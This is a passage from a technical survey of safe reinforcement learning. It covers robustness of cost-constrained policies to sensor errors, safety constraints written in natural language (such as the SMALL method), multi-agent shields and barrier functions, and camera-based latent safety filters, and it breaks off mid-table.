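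Random noise did far less damage than the worst case, but the cost of 16.7 was still more than three times the limit. Liu and colleagues drew the random errors independently at each step, so they partly cancelled out, whereas the maximising errors can push the car the same way at every step. They did not test a constant sensor bias. Such a bias would also persist, but not necessarily in the harmful direction, so its effect could lie anywhere between no harm and the worst case.

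Other algorithms have the same vulnerability. Liu and colleagues also tested three other cost-constrained methods on Car-Run. Without observation errors, the methods' costs were close to zero. With errors chosen to maximise cost, they were between 23 and 168, depending on the method and its settings.

### Training with wrong observations

The obvious remedy is to train the policy under the errors it should withstand. Liu and colleagues gave the agent corrupted observations during training, while the reward and cost still came from the true state. They increased the error size gradually, because strong errors at the start can prevent the agent from exploring. A trained policy that meets the cost limit under the worst possible errors of size ε also meets it under all other errors of that size.

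The next table covers two tasks with three simulated robots each. In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The error size was 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. "Worst-case" means the higher of the two costs under cost-maximising and reward-maximising errors. The robust policies were trained under the reward-maximising errors. The last column compares the two policies' rewards without errors.

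| Task | Ordinary policy, random errors | Ordinary policy, worst-case errors | Robust policy, worst-case errors | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 20.5 | 79.0 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 29.6 | 89.2 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 14.3 | 24.1 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.9 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 34% |

Without observation errors, every ordinary policy met the cost limit of 5. Random noise pushed the cost above the limit in four of the six tasks, and worst-case errors did so in all six. Robust training reduced the worst-case cost in every task, but three of the six policies still slightly exceeded the limit. It also made the policies themselves more conservative, so the robot loses between a tenth and a half of the reward even when its sensors work perfectly.

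Remedies that need less computation did not work as well. Training under random noise barely reduced reward in Car-Run and lowered the cost under random noise to 1.0, but the worst-case cost remained at 184. The bound suggests making the policy less sensitive, so another method penalised different responses to similar observations. It reduced the worst-case cost in Car-Run to 14 but raised it in Car-Circle from 89 to 126.

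The "worst-case" errors were not always the worst, because the software finds them with learned estimates of cost and reward, which can be wrong. In Drone-Circle, the errors that changed the action most caused a cost of 42 for the ordinary policy and 12 for the robust one, both higher than the figures in the table. The theoretical guarantee requires the true worst case, so a good test result under the errors the software finds does not show that the guarantee holds.

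### Other kinds of error

Robustness to one kind of error does not always carry over to another. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, tested errors that can each differ from the last only by a limited amount. The limit loosens during the run, so the errors can build up. They compared these with the cost-maximising errors on four simulated tasks. The table shows the average cost for policies trained in two ways.

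| Task | Trained on cost-maximising errors: same errors | Trained on cost-maximising errors: linked errors | TCRL: cost-maximising errors | TCRL: linked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 8.6 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| Ball-Run | 4.6 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Car-Run | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

In the two tasks with a ball, policies trained on cost-maximising errors had much higher costs under the linked errors. TCRL handled the linked errors better in every task but did worse under the cost-maximising ones. Its main component is a network that estimates the highest future cost the policy could incur if its observations were wrong within a given bound, and the cost limit applies to this estimate instead of the ordinary average cost. Without errors, TCRL earned 7–17% less reward than ordinary training.

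Sensor noise in traffic usually occurs without an attacker, but it can still raise a policy's average cost. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) replayed recorded traffic in a simulator and added normally distributed noise to a car's laser distance readings. They tested each policy on 500 scenes at every noise level, assigning a cost of 2 to each collision or departure from the road. The average cost of a CPO policy rose from about 2 without noise to more than 10, even at fairly low noise levels.

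In a second version, an extra network predicted how many steps remained until the next breach, up to 60 steps ahead, and the policy received this prediction along with the sensor readings. Its cost stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. The network computes its prediction from the same readings, so it adds no new information about the road. The benefit seems to come from steadier behaviour, since noise changed the second policy's steering and acceleration much less. Without noise, however, the second policy reached its destination in 82% of scenes, compared with 88% for plain CPO. The researchers tested only this type of noise, whose average is zero, and left more realistic sensor faults to future work.

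## Safety constraints written in natural language

A cost limit requires someone to write a cost function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu et al., 2020) gives the example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". Written mathematically, this rule becomes a sum over all time steps, with a condition on every earlier step. Someone who cannot write that formula can still tell a robot to keep away from the water, and the same sentence can also apply when the robot gets a new task.

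### The decision problem

With language-specified constraints, a mapping M assigns to each sentence x a cost function Cˣ(s, a), which is 1 if taking action a in state s breaches the sentence and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise average reward, subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ Cˣ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

The agent receives the constraint as a sentence but never receives the true costs, because the mapping from sentence to costs is hidden. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define this problem for one agent. In *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) extend it to teams, where each agent has its own cost.

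If the sentence is "keep out of the water", the cost Cˣ is 1 whenever the agent stands in water. The learning software has to predict this cost from the sentence and the observation, so the prediction can be wrong if the observation misrepresents where the agent is.

### Early methods for a single agent

Yang and colleagues describe an earlier system by Prakash and colleagues that trained a checker to recognise breaches of a written rule and gave a negative reward for each one. Yang and colleagues instead kept cost separate from reward. They collected from online workers 984 sentences for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. The sentences limit how often the agent may enter an area, set a minimum distance, or forbid something only after an earlier event.

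The constraint interpreter, a neural network, marks the forbidden squares in the agent's view and predicts how many visits the written constraint allows. It first learns from true costs while the agent moves at random. The researchers then freeze it and train the policy on its predictions, because training both at once risks fitting the policy to inaccurate marks. On new tasks, the resulting policy violated the constraints less than one that received the text and the observation without an interpreter.

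Lou and colleagues removed the need for true costs by using pretrained language models to compare each constraint with a written description of the agent's situation. If the two were similar enough, the predicted cost was 1. On a grid task, the method detected 98% of real breaches, and 89.8% of the breaches it predicted were real. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms may explain why some of their policies were safer than policies trained on true costs.

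### How SMALL turns a sentence into a cost

SMALL, a method by Wang and colleagues, applies this idea to several agents. At the start of an episode, the software picks a sentence, such as one that describes magic shoes for walking on lava and meadow, then adds "But you cannot swim." The language model GPT-3.5 condenses the sentence to a short rule, such as "avoid water".

A second language model, based on BERT, converts the rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers first fine-tune this encoder on groups of three sentences, two that forbid the same thing and one that forbids something else. Training penalizes the encoder unless the embeddings of the two matching sentences are closer together, by a set margin, than those of a non-matching pair.

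The agent's situation must also be described in text, so fixed rules turn the simulator's data into descriptions such as "Agent is adjacent to a water tile. Hazard nearby!" The encoder embeds the description, and the software calculates the cosine similarity between this embedding and that of the safety rule. The similarity is close to 1 if the two embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

Similarity alone is a poor test for a breach, since standing beside water and standing in it produce similar descriptions. SMALL therefore also gives the constraint and the description to Llama3-8B, a small language model, and asks whether the agent has broken the constraint. The answer sets a flag v to 1 for yes or 0 for no. The predicted cost is

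ĉ = v × similarity

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 in the water and 0.7 beside it. With correct flags, the predicted costs are 0.8 and 0. A Lagrangian learner then penalises the sum of all agents' predicted costs. The policy also receives the rule's embedding so that it can respond to different sentences.

The similarity scales the cost, so a breach with a true cost of 1 is recorded here as 0.8. A limit of 4 on the recorded cost would therefore allow 5 breaches, even if every flag were correct.

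### Results on the LaMaSafe benchmark

Wang and colleagues built the LaMaSafe benchmark to test the method. In its grid tasks, two agents each look for a ball among tiles of lava, water and grass. In its continuous tasks, three types of simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant", travel to goals while avoiding hazards and each other.

The main experiments compared SMALL with MAPPO and HAPPO, two standard multi-agent algorithms. SMALL generally earned slightly lower rewards, and its costs fell to very low levels in almost every task. This is a weak test, because the standard algorithms received the embedded sentence but no cost, so nothing in their training discouraged breaches. A comparison with algorithms trained on true costs is more informative. In a difficult task with four ants, most versions of SMALL performed about as well as these algorithms or slightly worse.

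The benchmark also tests a narrow range of constraints. The paper lists 83 sentences for the grid tasks, and all of them permit lava and grass, forbid water and warn against collisions. They test whether the software recognises one rule in many wordings, but hardly test whether it can tell different rules apart.

The researchers also removed parts of SMALL one at a time, in an easy task with two ants.

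| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.62 ± 2.13 | 5.82 ± 4.24 |
| Without fine-tuning the encoder | 6.33 ± 3.42 | 10.45 ± 3.94 |
| Without the condensing model | 12.50 ± 2.50 | 10.75 ± 3.65 |
| Without the short scene description | 7.89 ± 3.10 | 9.62 ± 4.01 |
| Without the yes-or-no flag | 5.12 ± 1.46 | 4.78 ± 1.07 |

Removing any one of the first three parts raised the cost by between 65% and 85%, but this evidence is limited because the paper used only three training runs per method. If the margins are standard deviations over those runs, the difference between 10.45 and 5.82 is only about 1.4 standard errors. The flag's effect on reward is clearer. Without the flag, every situation that resembles the rule has a cost, including safe ones, so the agents become overcautious and lose more than half their reward.

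### Three places where error enters

If an agent is standing in water that the written constraint forbids, the true cost is 1, but three errors can make the predicted cost 0.

| Error | Condensed rule | Scene description | Flag | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | avoid water | on a water tile | 1 | 0.8 |
| Sentence misunderstood | avoid lava | on a water tile | 0 | 0 |
| Rule and scene matched wrongly | avoid water | on a water tile | 0 | 0 |
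| Scene misdescribed | avoid water | on a grass tile | 0 | 0 |

The learner receives only the number in the last column, which does not reveal which error occurred, or that there was one at all.

Long or indirect sentences are easy to misunderstand. When Lou and colleagues left out the condensing step on a grid filled with lava, constraint violations rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode. Language models newer than GPT-3.5 probably make fewer such mistakes, but some sentences are ambiguous even to people. For example, "Keep away from the water" does not specify a distance.

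Researchers have studied wrong matches most closely in systems that compare camera images directly with sentences, using vision-language models such as CLIP, which scores how well an image fits a caption. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) added CLIP scores to the training of simulated racing cars and argued that CLIP detects danger before a collision. But in a later paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), they found that none of the CLIP scores rose before contact in the racing task. In driving simulations, their method reduced the share of catastrophic episodes from 31.6% to 19.4% on large maps with dense traffic, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% on small maps with light traffic.

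These methods kept the simulator's true cost and used CLIP as an additional signal. One part of the signal was supposed to adjust the Lagrange multiplier, but it never exceeded 0.005, which was far too small to matter when the typical gap between actual cost and the limit was 15.2. Averaging the scores over a whole round of training also removed any information about when danger arose.

A third paper, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), examined what such a score measures. It compared images with four captions about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The resulting score fell about 20 steps before contact, but the drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was far away and only 0.34 when it was near, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Negating all four safe captions hardly changed the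 result. The score mainly measured whether the image looked like a racing car on a track.

A policy can improve even if the safety score in its reward does not detect hazards. In a driving task, Tetteh and Fleming used the score to scale a reward bonus. The catastrophe rate was 28.1% without the bonus and 19.2% with it. When they replaced the score with a constant, the rate was 17.6%, too close to 19.2% to distinguish in this experiment.

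These results do not apply directly to SMALL, which compares text with text and uses a second model to check for a breach. But they show why that check is useful, since a similarity score may not separate "walk on the water" from "do not walk on the water", which describe almost the same scene.

### When the scene description is wrong

Better language models can reduce the first two errors, but they cannot correct a false description of the scene if they have no other information about it. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that robot planners cannot enforce a rule about a hazard that perception missed or attached to the wrong object.

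Some newer methods use observations differently but still depend on them. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes a short program that takes an observation and returns 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. An engineer can read the program to check that it matches the written constraint. The model is also prompted to count near misses as unsafe, which could compensate for a small error in distance but not for an observation that lists water as grass. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the filter receives camera views instead of written scene descriptions, along with a sentence such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle".

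When a safety rule depends on past events, a single observation error can affect many later decisions. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to compare a sentence with everything the agent has observed and done so far, so it can handle rules such as "Don't touch lava after you touch grass". The network also assigns small costs to earlier steps that lead towards a breach. Policies trained on these predictions broke the rules up to four times less often than policies trained on the true cost, which was given only when a breach occurred. But if the observation misses the agent's one step onto grass, every later step onto lava will look permitted.

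A similar problem can occur without physical sensors. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) applies the approach to agents that write text, with rules such as "Do not reveal private data". An agent that understands this rule correctly may still reveal a private address if nothing in the conversation shows that the address is private.

### A breach with a predicted cost of zero

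Suppose the sentence permits lava and grass but forbids water, and GPT-3.5 condenses it correctly. The agent steps into a pool full of weeds, which its camera software labels as grass. SMALL's rules then produce the description "Agent is on a grass tile. Hazard detected!" Llama3-8B compares this with the constraint, which permits grass, and outputs "no". This sets the flag to 0, so the predicted cost is 0 regardless of the similarity. The true cost is 1, so the prediction is wrong even though every language component worked correctly.

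This error also affects what the agent learns. Suppose that crossing the pool takes one step and brings 2 extra units of reward, the Lagrange multiplier is 4, and the similarity for a recognised breach is 0.8. If the software always recognises the water, each crossing has a penalty of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, and the agent does better by walking around. If the software mistakes the water for grass in 60% of crossings, the average penalty falls to 0.4 × 3.2 = 1.28, and the agent does better by crossing.

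A rising multiplier cannot fully correct this, because it responds only to the recorded cost. A limit of 4 per episode then allows 4 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8) = 12.5 crossings on average, compared with 5 if the software always recognises the water. In both cases, the training record would show the policy meeting its limit.

The effect at run time depends on when the agent misreads the pool. If it recognises the pool from the bank and misreads it only after stepping in, it learns that entering water it can see brings little penalty, and it will keep entering water even after an engineer repairs the camera software. If it already misreads the pool from the bank, its policy receives the same input as for real grass, so the agent walks in however well it was trained.

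SMALL calculates the cost from each agent's own observation, so one misreading can affect both the policy's input and the cost that should correct the policy. A cost-constrained robot can avoid this problem during training if separate laboratory instruments record its constraint violations. For SMALL, researchers could protect the cost signal by writing the training descriptions from measurements more accurate than the agent's own.

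Lou and colleagues provide some evidence that inaccurate cost predictions can ruin training. When they replaced their pre-trained encoder with a simpler network, its cost predictions were poor and training collapsed. The same network worked well when the learner received true costs. However, the errors in that experiment came from wrong matches, not wrong observations.

None of the main experiments by Yang, Lou, Dong or Wang and their colleagues added noise or false labels to the observations. The grid agents of Yang and colleagues saw only a 7-by-7 part of a 13-by-13 map, so their input was incomplete but correct. Tetteh and Fleming changed the camera position and found that the useful view differed from task to task, but they did not add sensor errors. The claim that wrong observations corrupt a text-derived cost is therefore an inference from how these methods work, and none of these studies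 measured the size of the effect.

*From Words to Safety* (2025) provides the closest practical evidence. It tested a language-based safety filter for robot navigation in simulation and on real hardware, and it lists ambiguous instructions, missed objects and drift in the robot's position estimate as causes of incorrect safe sets. The filter checks actions at run time and does not train a policy on predicted costs, so the paper supports the concern about misdescribed scenes but not the calculation about training.

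## Several agents acting at once

For a single agent, the state determines which actions are safe, but in a team, the result of one agent's action also depends on what the others do at the same moment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a blue and an orange agent in a row of cells. Each can move left, stay or move right. If the blue agent is directly to the left of the orange one, the nine joint actions have the following outcomes.

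| | Orange moves left | Orange stays | Orange moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue moves left | safe | safe | safe |
| Blue stays | collision | safe | safe |
| Blue moves right | collision | collision | safe |

Moving right is safe for the blue agent only if the orange agent also moves right. A list of allowed actions for the blue agent alone must either include this move, which risks a collision, or leave it out, which prevents the two agents from moving right together.

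Checking joint actions avoids this problem, but their number grows quickly as agents are added. The next table assumes a 5-by-5 grid on which each agent has five actions.

| Agents | Joint states | Joint actions | State-action combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| 2 | 625 | 25 | 15,625 |
| 4 | 390,625 | 625 | 244 million |
| 8 | 153 billion | 390,625 | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

When positions are hidden, a support-based shield for two agents on this grid might have to consider up to 2⁶²⁵ − 1 sets of joint states, a number with 189 digits. But eight agents form only 28 pairs, so most designs for large teams check pairs or small neighbourhoods.

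### One shield or several

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues build a central shield by solving a safety game in which the player picks a joint action. If the team proposes an unsafe joint action, the shield changes as few agents' actions as possible. For example, when the blue agent stays and the orange agent tries to move left, the shield makes orange stay and penalises only orange. The computation needed to build this shield grows exponentially with the number of agents.

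A second design therefore divides the space into regions, each with its own shield, which agents join when they enter and leave when they move out. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that the part of the state space such a shield covers does not depend on the size of the whole team. On six grid and navigation tasks, both designs kept the agents safe during learning, and the regional shields could handle more agents.

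Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) point out in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that regional shields can cause delays at the borders between regions. Suppose one agent follows another towards a border. The shield on their side has no information about whether the next region has room for the leader, so it blocks the follower in case the leader stays where it is.

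Xiao and colleagues instead give each agent a shield that covers the states it could reach in the next k steps. Shields merge when agents approach each other and split when they move apart. In grid tasks with four agents, both regional and dynamic shields prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps to reach their targets. In a continuous task, agents with dynamic shields had no collisions, while agents trained with only a collision penalty averaged 1.3 per test run in teams of four, 10 in teams of eight and 38.2 in teams of twelve.

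In these tests, the shields used the exact dynamics and the agents had a special braking action. In a further experiment, the shields used a learned model and the agents had no braking action. The safety rate fell below 100% but stayed above 90%. Both conditions changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the learned model. Braking matters because k has to cover the time the agents need to stop.

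### Local shields without communication

A central or merged shield needs the positions of all the agents it protects. Agents that can't communicate need separate lists of allowed actions, and every combination of actions from these lists has to be safe. For blue and orange, the largest such lists let blue move left or stay and let orange stay or move right. These lists permit four of the six safe joint actions, but the agents can no longer move left together or right together.

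*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method that builds such lists from a central shield. It starts with one safe joint action and adds actions to each agent's list as long as every combination remains safe. The paper's own method prepares several sets of local rules, each certified as safe, and lets the agents learn which set brings the most reward. For example, one set might let blue do anything but require orange to always move right, so the two could move right together but orange could never stop.

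*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) extends local shields to agents that see only part of the grid. The software computes a safe combination of local lists for each situation the team could be in. Each agent then tracks all the situations that fit its own observations and allows only actions that are on its list in all of them.

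Two agents may see different things and so consider different situations possible. Their joint action is still safe if both consider the true situation possible, because each then chooses from its list for that situation.

Memory can coordinate agents even when they receive no useful observations. In one example, two agents start from known positions and follow a fixed sequence of safe states, while each shield tracks which step comes next. A model checker found that the probability of an unsafe state or a stuck shield was zero. The method relies on both agents starting at the positions specified in the model and staying synchronized.

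Yang and Yoshida also tested agents that chose at random from their allowed actions on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacles. An agent with a viewing radius of 1 sees the neighbouring cells, and one with a radius of 0 sees nothing around it. The table shows the results for their least cautious shield.

| Agents | Shield and viewing radius | Collision | Shield stuck | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
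| 2 | no shield | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | shield, radius 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | shield, radius 1 | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | shield, radius 0 | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | no shield | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | shield, radius 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | shield, radius 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

A more cautious shield never got stuck, but it often kept agents from moving, and only about 5% of two-agent runs reached both targets. Poor visibility reduced the agents' progress but caused no collisions. The observations were incomplete but never wrong, so no agent ruled out the true situation.

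### Barrier functions for neighbouring agents

A barrier function for the distance between two robots depends on how both of them move. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2025) states that guaranteeing one agent's safety therefore requires its neighbours to cooperate. A central quadratic program can choose all the robots' control inputs together, but it becomes too slow for large teams.

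Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, give each agent its own filter. Their algorithm, MADDPG-CBF, uses one type of barrier for cooperative agents and another for obstacles. The barrier for a pair of agents limits how fast they may approach each other:

closing speed ≤ √(2 × combined braking × (distance − minimum distance))

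Suppose two robots can each brake at 1 metre per second squared and are 2 metres farther apart than the minimum distance. If both brake, they can safely approach each other at up to √(2 × 2 × 2), or 2.8 metres per second. If only one brakes at that speed, they close by 4 metres before the approach stops, twice the room available. For an obstacle, the filter counts only the robot's own braking, which lowers the limit to 2 metres per second.

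In simulations with three obstacles, two patrolling robots had no collisions in 25,000 training episodes when they used MADDPG-CBF, which adds barrier-function filters to the MADDPG learning algorithm. Without the filters, there were 12,634 collisions. Each filter received the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby agents, and another agent's acceleration is usually harder to measure than its position.

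*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves that local barrier functions can keep a whole team of agents safe without a central controller. Each agent's function depends on its own state and the states of the neighbours it observes, and is negative whenever a neighbour is too close. The agent must limit how fast this function falls, taking its neighbours' movements into account. If every agent starts with a non-negative value and meets this condition, no value ever becomes negative. Qin and colleagues call the condition a contract among the agents.

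"Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates" uses neural networks that learn the barrier and the policy together. The networks were trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024, with each additional agent using a copy of the same networks. Safety rates remained high, but the paper acknowledges that the method can't guarantee complete safety because the networks may violate the barrier condition in states missing from the training data. The safety rate is the average share of time that agents spend in the safe set, so even at 99.9%, about one agent in a team of 1,024 would be outside it at any moment.

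*Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents DGPPO, which also works when the dynamics are unknown. For each agent, a network predicts the worst value the safety constraint will reach under the current policy, and this prediction serves as the barrier. If an agent's action meets the barrier condition, training uses it to improve task performance; otherwise, training reduces the violation.

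Each agent observes only neighbours within a fixed radius, so a barrier value could jump when another agent comes into range. The network can prevent this by learning to give almost no weight to neighbours near the edge of that range. Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO with three agents on seven simulated tasks, and with five and seven agents on one of them. Close to 100% of agents stayed safe for the entire run, which is a stricter measure than the share of time spent safe. The guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, which Zhang and colleagues write is hard to achieve by learning.

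### Cost limits for a team

Gu, Kuba and colleagues introduced multi-agent constrained policy optimisation in 2021. It extends CPO, the single-agent method that searches for policies near the current one. The agents update their policies one after another, and each takes earlier updates into account. Suppose a team's average cost is 8 against a limit of 10, and two agents each find a change that would add 2 on its own. If both make their changes at once and the effects add up, the cost rises to 12. If they update in turn, the first change brings the cost to 10, so the second agent can't make a change that raises it further.

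A related algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses cost multipliers. Zhang and colleagues compared it with DGPPO at a cost limit of zero and found that MAPPO-Lagrangian's official implementation set the multipliers' learning rate to 10⁻⁷. At that rate, a multiplier rises by only 0.01 even if the cost exceeds the limit by 10 for 10,000 updates, so it works almost like a fixed penalty. The policies focused on either safety or task performance, depending on the multiplier's starting value. With a learning rate of 0.1, training became unstable.

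A cost limit of zero is especially hard for Lagrangian methods because the cost can't fall below zero, so the ordinary update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how MAPPO-Lagrangian performs with a higher limit.

As with one agent, nothing checks the team's actions after training. If the limit applies to the sum of the agents' costs, as in SMALL, one agent can also cause all the breaches that the limit allows.

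### Two cars that disagree

Agents in a team can have different estimates of the same situation. Suppose cars A and B approach a crossing on different roads at the same speed. Each car's filter lets the car enter only if it is at least 1 metre nearer to the crossing than the other car, and otherwise stops it at the line. With correct readings, the filters can never let both cars enter, because the cars can't each be nearer than the other.

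Now suppose both cars are 10 metres from the crossing, but each places the other 2 metres too far back.

| Car | Its own distance (m) | Other car's true distance (m) | Other car's estimated distance (m) | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 12 | enter |
| B | 10 | 10 | 12 | enter |

Both cars enter and collide, although each filter applied the rule correctly to its own reading. The safety guarantee assumes that both cars comply with the rule in the true state. Neither did, and neither could detect this from its reading. The guarantee by Qin and colleagues can fail in the same way, because each agent can meet its barrier condition at the estimated positions and violate it at the true ones.

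Requiring a lead of 3 metres instead of 1 would prevent this collision, but both cars would then stop whenever they were about equally far away. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock of this general kind among the open problems of barrier filters. The designer could let A go first whenever the difference is less than 3 metres, but both cars could then enter. Suppose A is 10 metres away and B is 8. A estimates that B is 10 metres away, so its filter calculates no difference and lets A go first. B estimates that A is 12 metres away, so its filter calculates a lead of 4 metres and lets B enter as well.

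The cars need to allow for the possible error when they apply the rule, as the local shields of Yang and Yoshida do. Suppose each filter allows for an error of up to 2 metres in either direction, and permits entry only if the rule would allow it for every position in that range. A's filter checks positions for B from 8 to 12 metres. B is never 3 metres nearer than A in this range, so A may enter. B's filter checks positions for A from 10 to 14 metres. If A is at 10, B's lead is only 2 metres, so B has to wait. The cars' readings still differ, but each range includes the other car's true position, and only one car enters.

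### What shared messages can and cannot fix

Another solution is to make the cars use the same information. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026), every vehicle broadcasts its state and route ten times a second. Each vehicle then predicts where it and its neighbours would stop if they all braked. The gap that would remain between two vehicles, minus a required clearance, is the margin they can use up by driving on instead of braking. The whole margin is divided between the two vehicles.

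The proof relies on both vehicles calculating the same budget. Suppose braking would leave a gap of 5.1 metres and the required clearance is 0.1 metres. At the filter's least cautious setting, the vehicles can use the remaining 5 metres, or 2.5 metres each if they share it equally. If each places the other 2 metres too far back, each calculates a budget of 7 metres and uses 3.5. Together they use 7 metres, but the gap is only 5.1 metres, so they collide.

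Broadcasting prevents this disagreement even if a vehicle's own position estimate is wrong, but it does not correct the estimate. Suppose B is 10 metres from the crossing but broadcasts a distance of 12. Both filters then calculate that A is nearer, so A enters and B waits. But B also uses the wrong estimate to decide where to stop, so it stops 2 metres past the line, possibly in A's path.

In simulations with 12 or 16 vehicles, learned policies had 1.39 collisions per kilometre without a filter and none with the new decentralised filter. With five barrier filters that checked only the next step, the rate was between 0.25 and 1.22, mostly because the filters sometimes found no input that satisfied their conditions. A centralised version of the new filter was no safer, and with 20 or more vehicles it took longer than the 0.1 seconds available for each decision. The decentralised version took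 8 milliseconds on average with 50 vehicles.

The researchers also used the filter to train the policies further, penalising each policy according to how much the filter changed its actions. When they tested the policies without the filter, collisions had fallen from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. This training would reduce the harm if the filter failed, but it does not protect a policy that receives wrong observations.

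Xu and colleagues then replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of a German roundabout with simulated vehicles that used the filter. Over 115 kilometres there were no collisions, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. The vehicles saved most of this time by entering smaller gaps. They were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating car if it was more than 1.4 seconds away, compared with 3.9 seconds for human drivers. The filter can allow such gaps because it has access to the other vehicles' positions and routes. It required only 10 centimetres of clearance between vehicles, so a 2-metre position error would be 20 times the clearance.

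### Delay, lost messages and limited range

Xu and colleagues assume that messages arrive reliably and without delay. At 50 kilometres per hour, the speed limit in most of their simulations, a car travels 2 metres in 0.14 seconds. If two cars use messages that old without correcting for the delay, each places the other 2 metres too far back, the same error as at the crossing. Each car has its own current position, so delay tends to make both calculate that they are ahead.

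A car can correct for most of this error by projecting the sender's position forward, if each message includes the time and the sender's speed. Under the simulations' braking limit of 6 metres per second squared, a projection over 0.14 seconds would be wrong by at most about 6 centimetres along a straight road. Over 0.2 seconds, the error could reach 12 centimetres, which is more than the required clearance.

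Lost messages make such gaps more likely. If 16 vehicles each broadcast to the other 15 ten times a second, a 1% failure rate means that 24 of the 2,400 deliveries are lost every second. A loss can affect only one direction, so that vehicle A has B's latest position while B still uses an old one for A. A filter that treats a vehicle as absent when its messages are missing would be more dangerous still. Stopping after every missed message would be safer, but only if the vehicles behind can stop too.

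Limited range is easier to handle because engineers can calculate how far an agent's sensors must reach. The filter by Xu and colleagues ignores vehicles too far away to collide before both could stop. For two of the simulated cars at 50 kilometres per hour, their formula gives a distance of about 47 metres between the cars' centres. A car that receives correct information about every vehicle within that distance loses no safety by ignoring the rest. But even a sensor with a range of 100 metres would not be enough if a building hid a car 20 metres away.

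Some experiments with teams limited what agents could observe, but none of those described here gave agents wrong readings of one another. Yang and Yoshida varied the viewing radius, Qin and colleagues limited it to ten times the safe distance, and Zhang and colleagues trained agents that observe only nearby objects. In all three cases, the agents received correct information about whatever they could observe. Xiao and colleagues tested an inaccurate model of how agents move, but not inaccurate positions. Xu and colleagues report no tests with noisy positions or with late or lost messages. These experiments therefore do not show how often a disagreement like the one at the crossing would cause a collision.

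## Safety filters learned from camera images

The shields and barrier functions described so far mostly need a state that a designer has defined, such as a distance, a speed or a cell on a grid. Some failures are very hard to define this way. If a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the closed end, the sweets fall out, but writing equations for the folds of the bag and the position of every sweet is hardly practical. A spill is easy to recognise in a photograph, though. Latent safety filters therefore learn from camera images both a compact description of the scene and a rule for when to override the robot.

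### From images to a safety decision

The method comes from Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It has four learned parts:

- An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent vector z.
- A world model predicts the next latent vector from the current one and an action. It learns from recordings of the robot, which must include some failures.
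- A classifier ℓ(z) returns a positive number if the scene looks safe and a negative one if it shows a failure. It learns from labelled images.
- A value function V(z) records whether the robot can still avoid failure.

The value function should satisfy

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where z′ is the latent vector that the world model predicts after action a. V is therefore negative if the robot has already failed or if every action leads to failure. The next table uses invented values for the bag of sweets.

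| Scene | ℓ | Best V′ the robot can reach | V |
|---|---|---|---|
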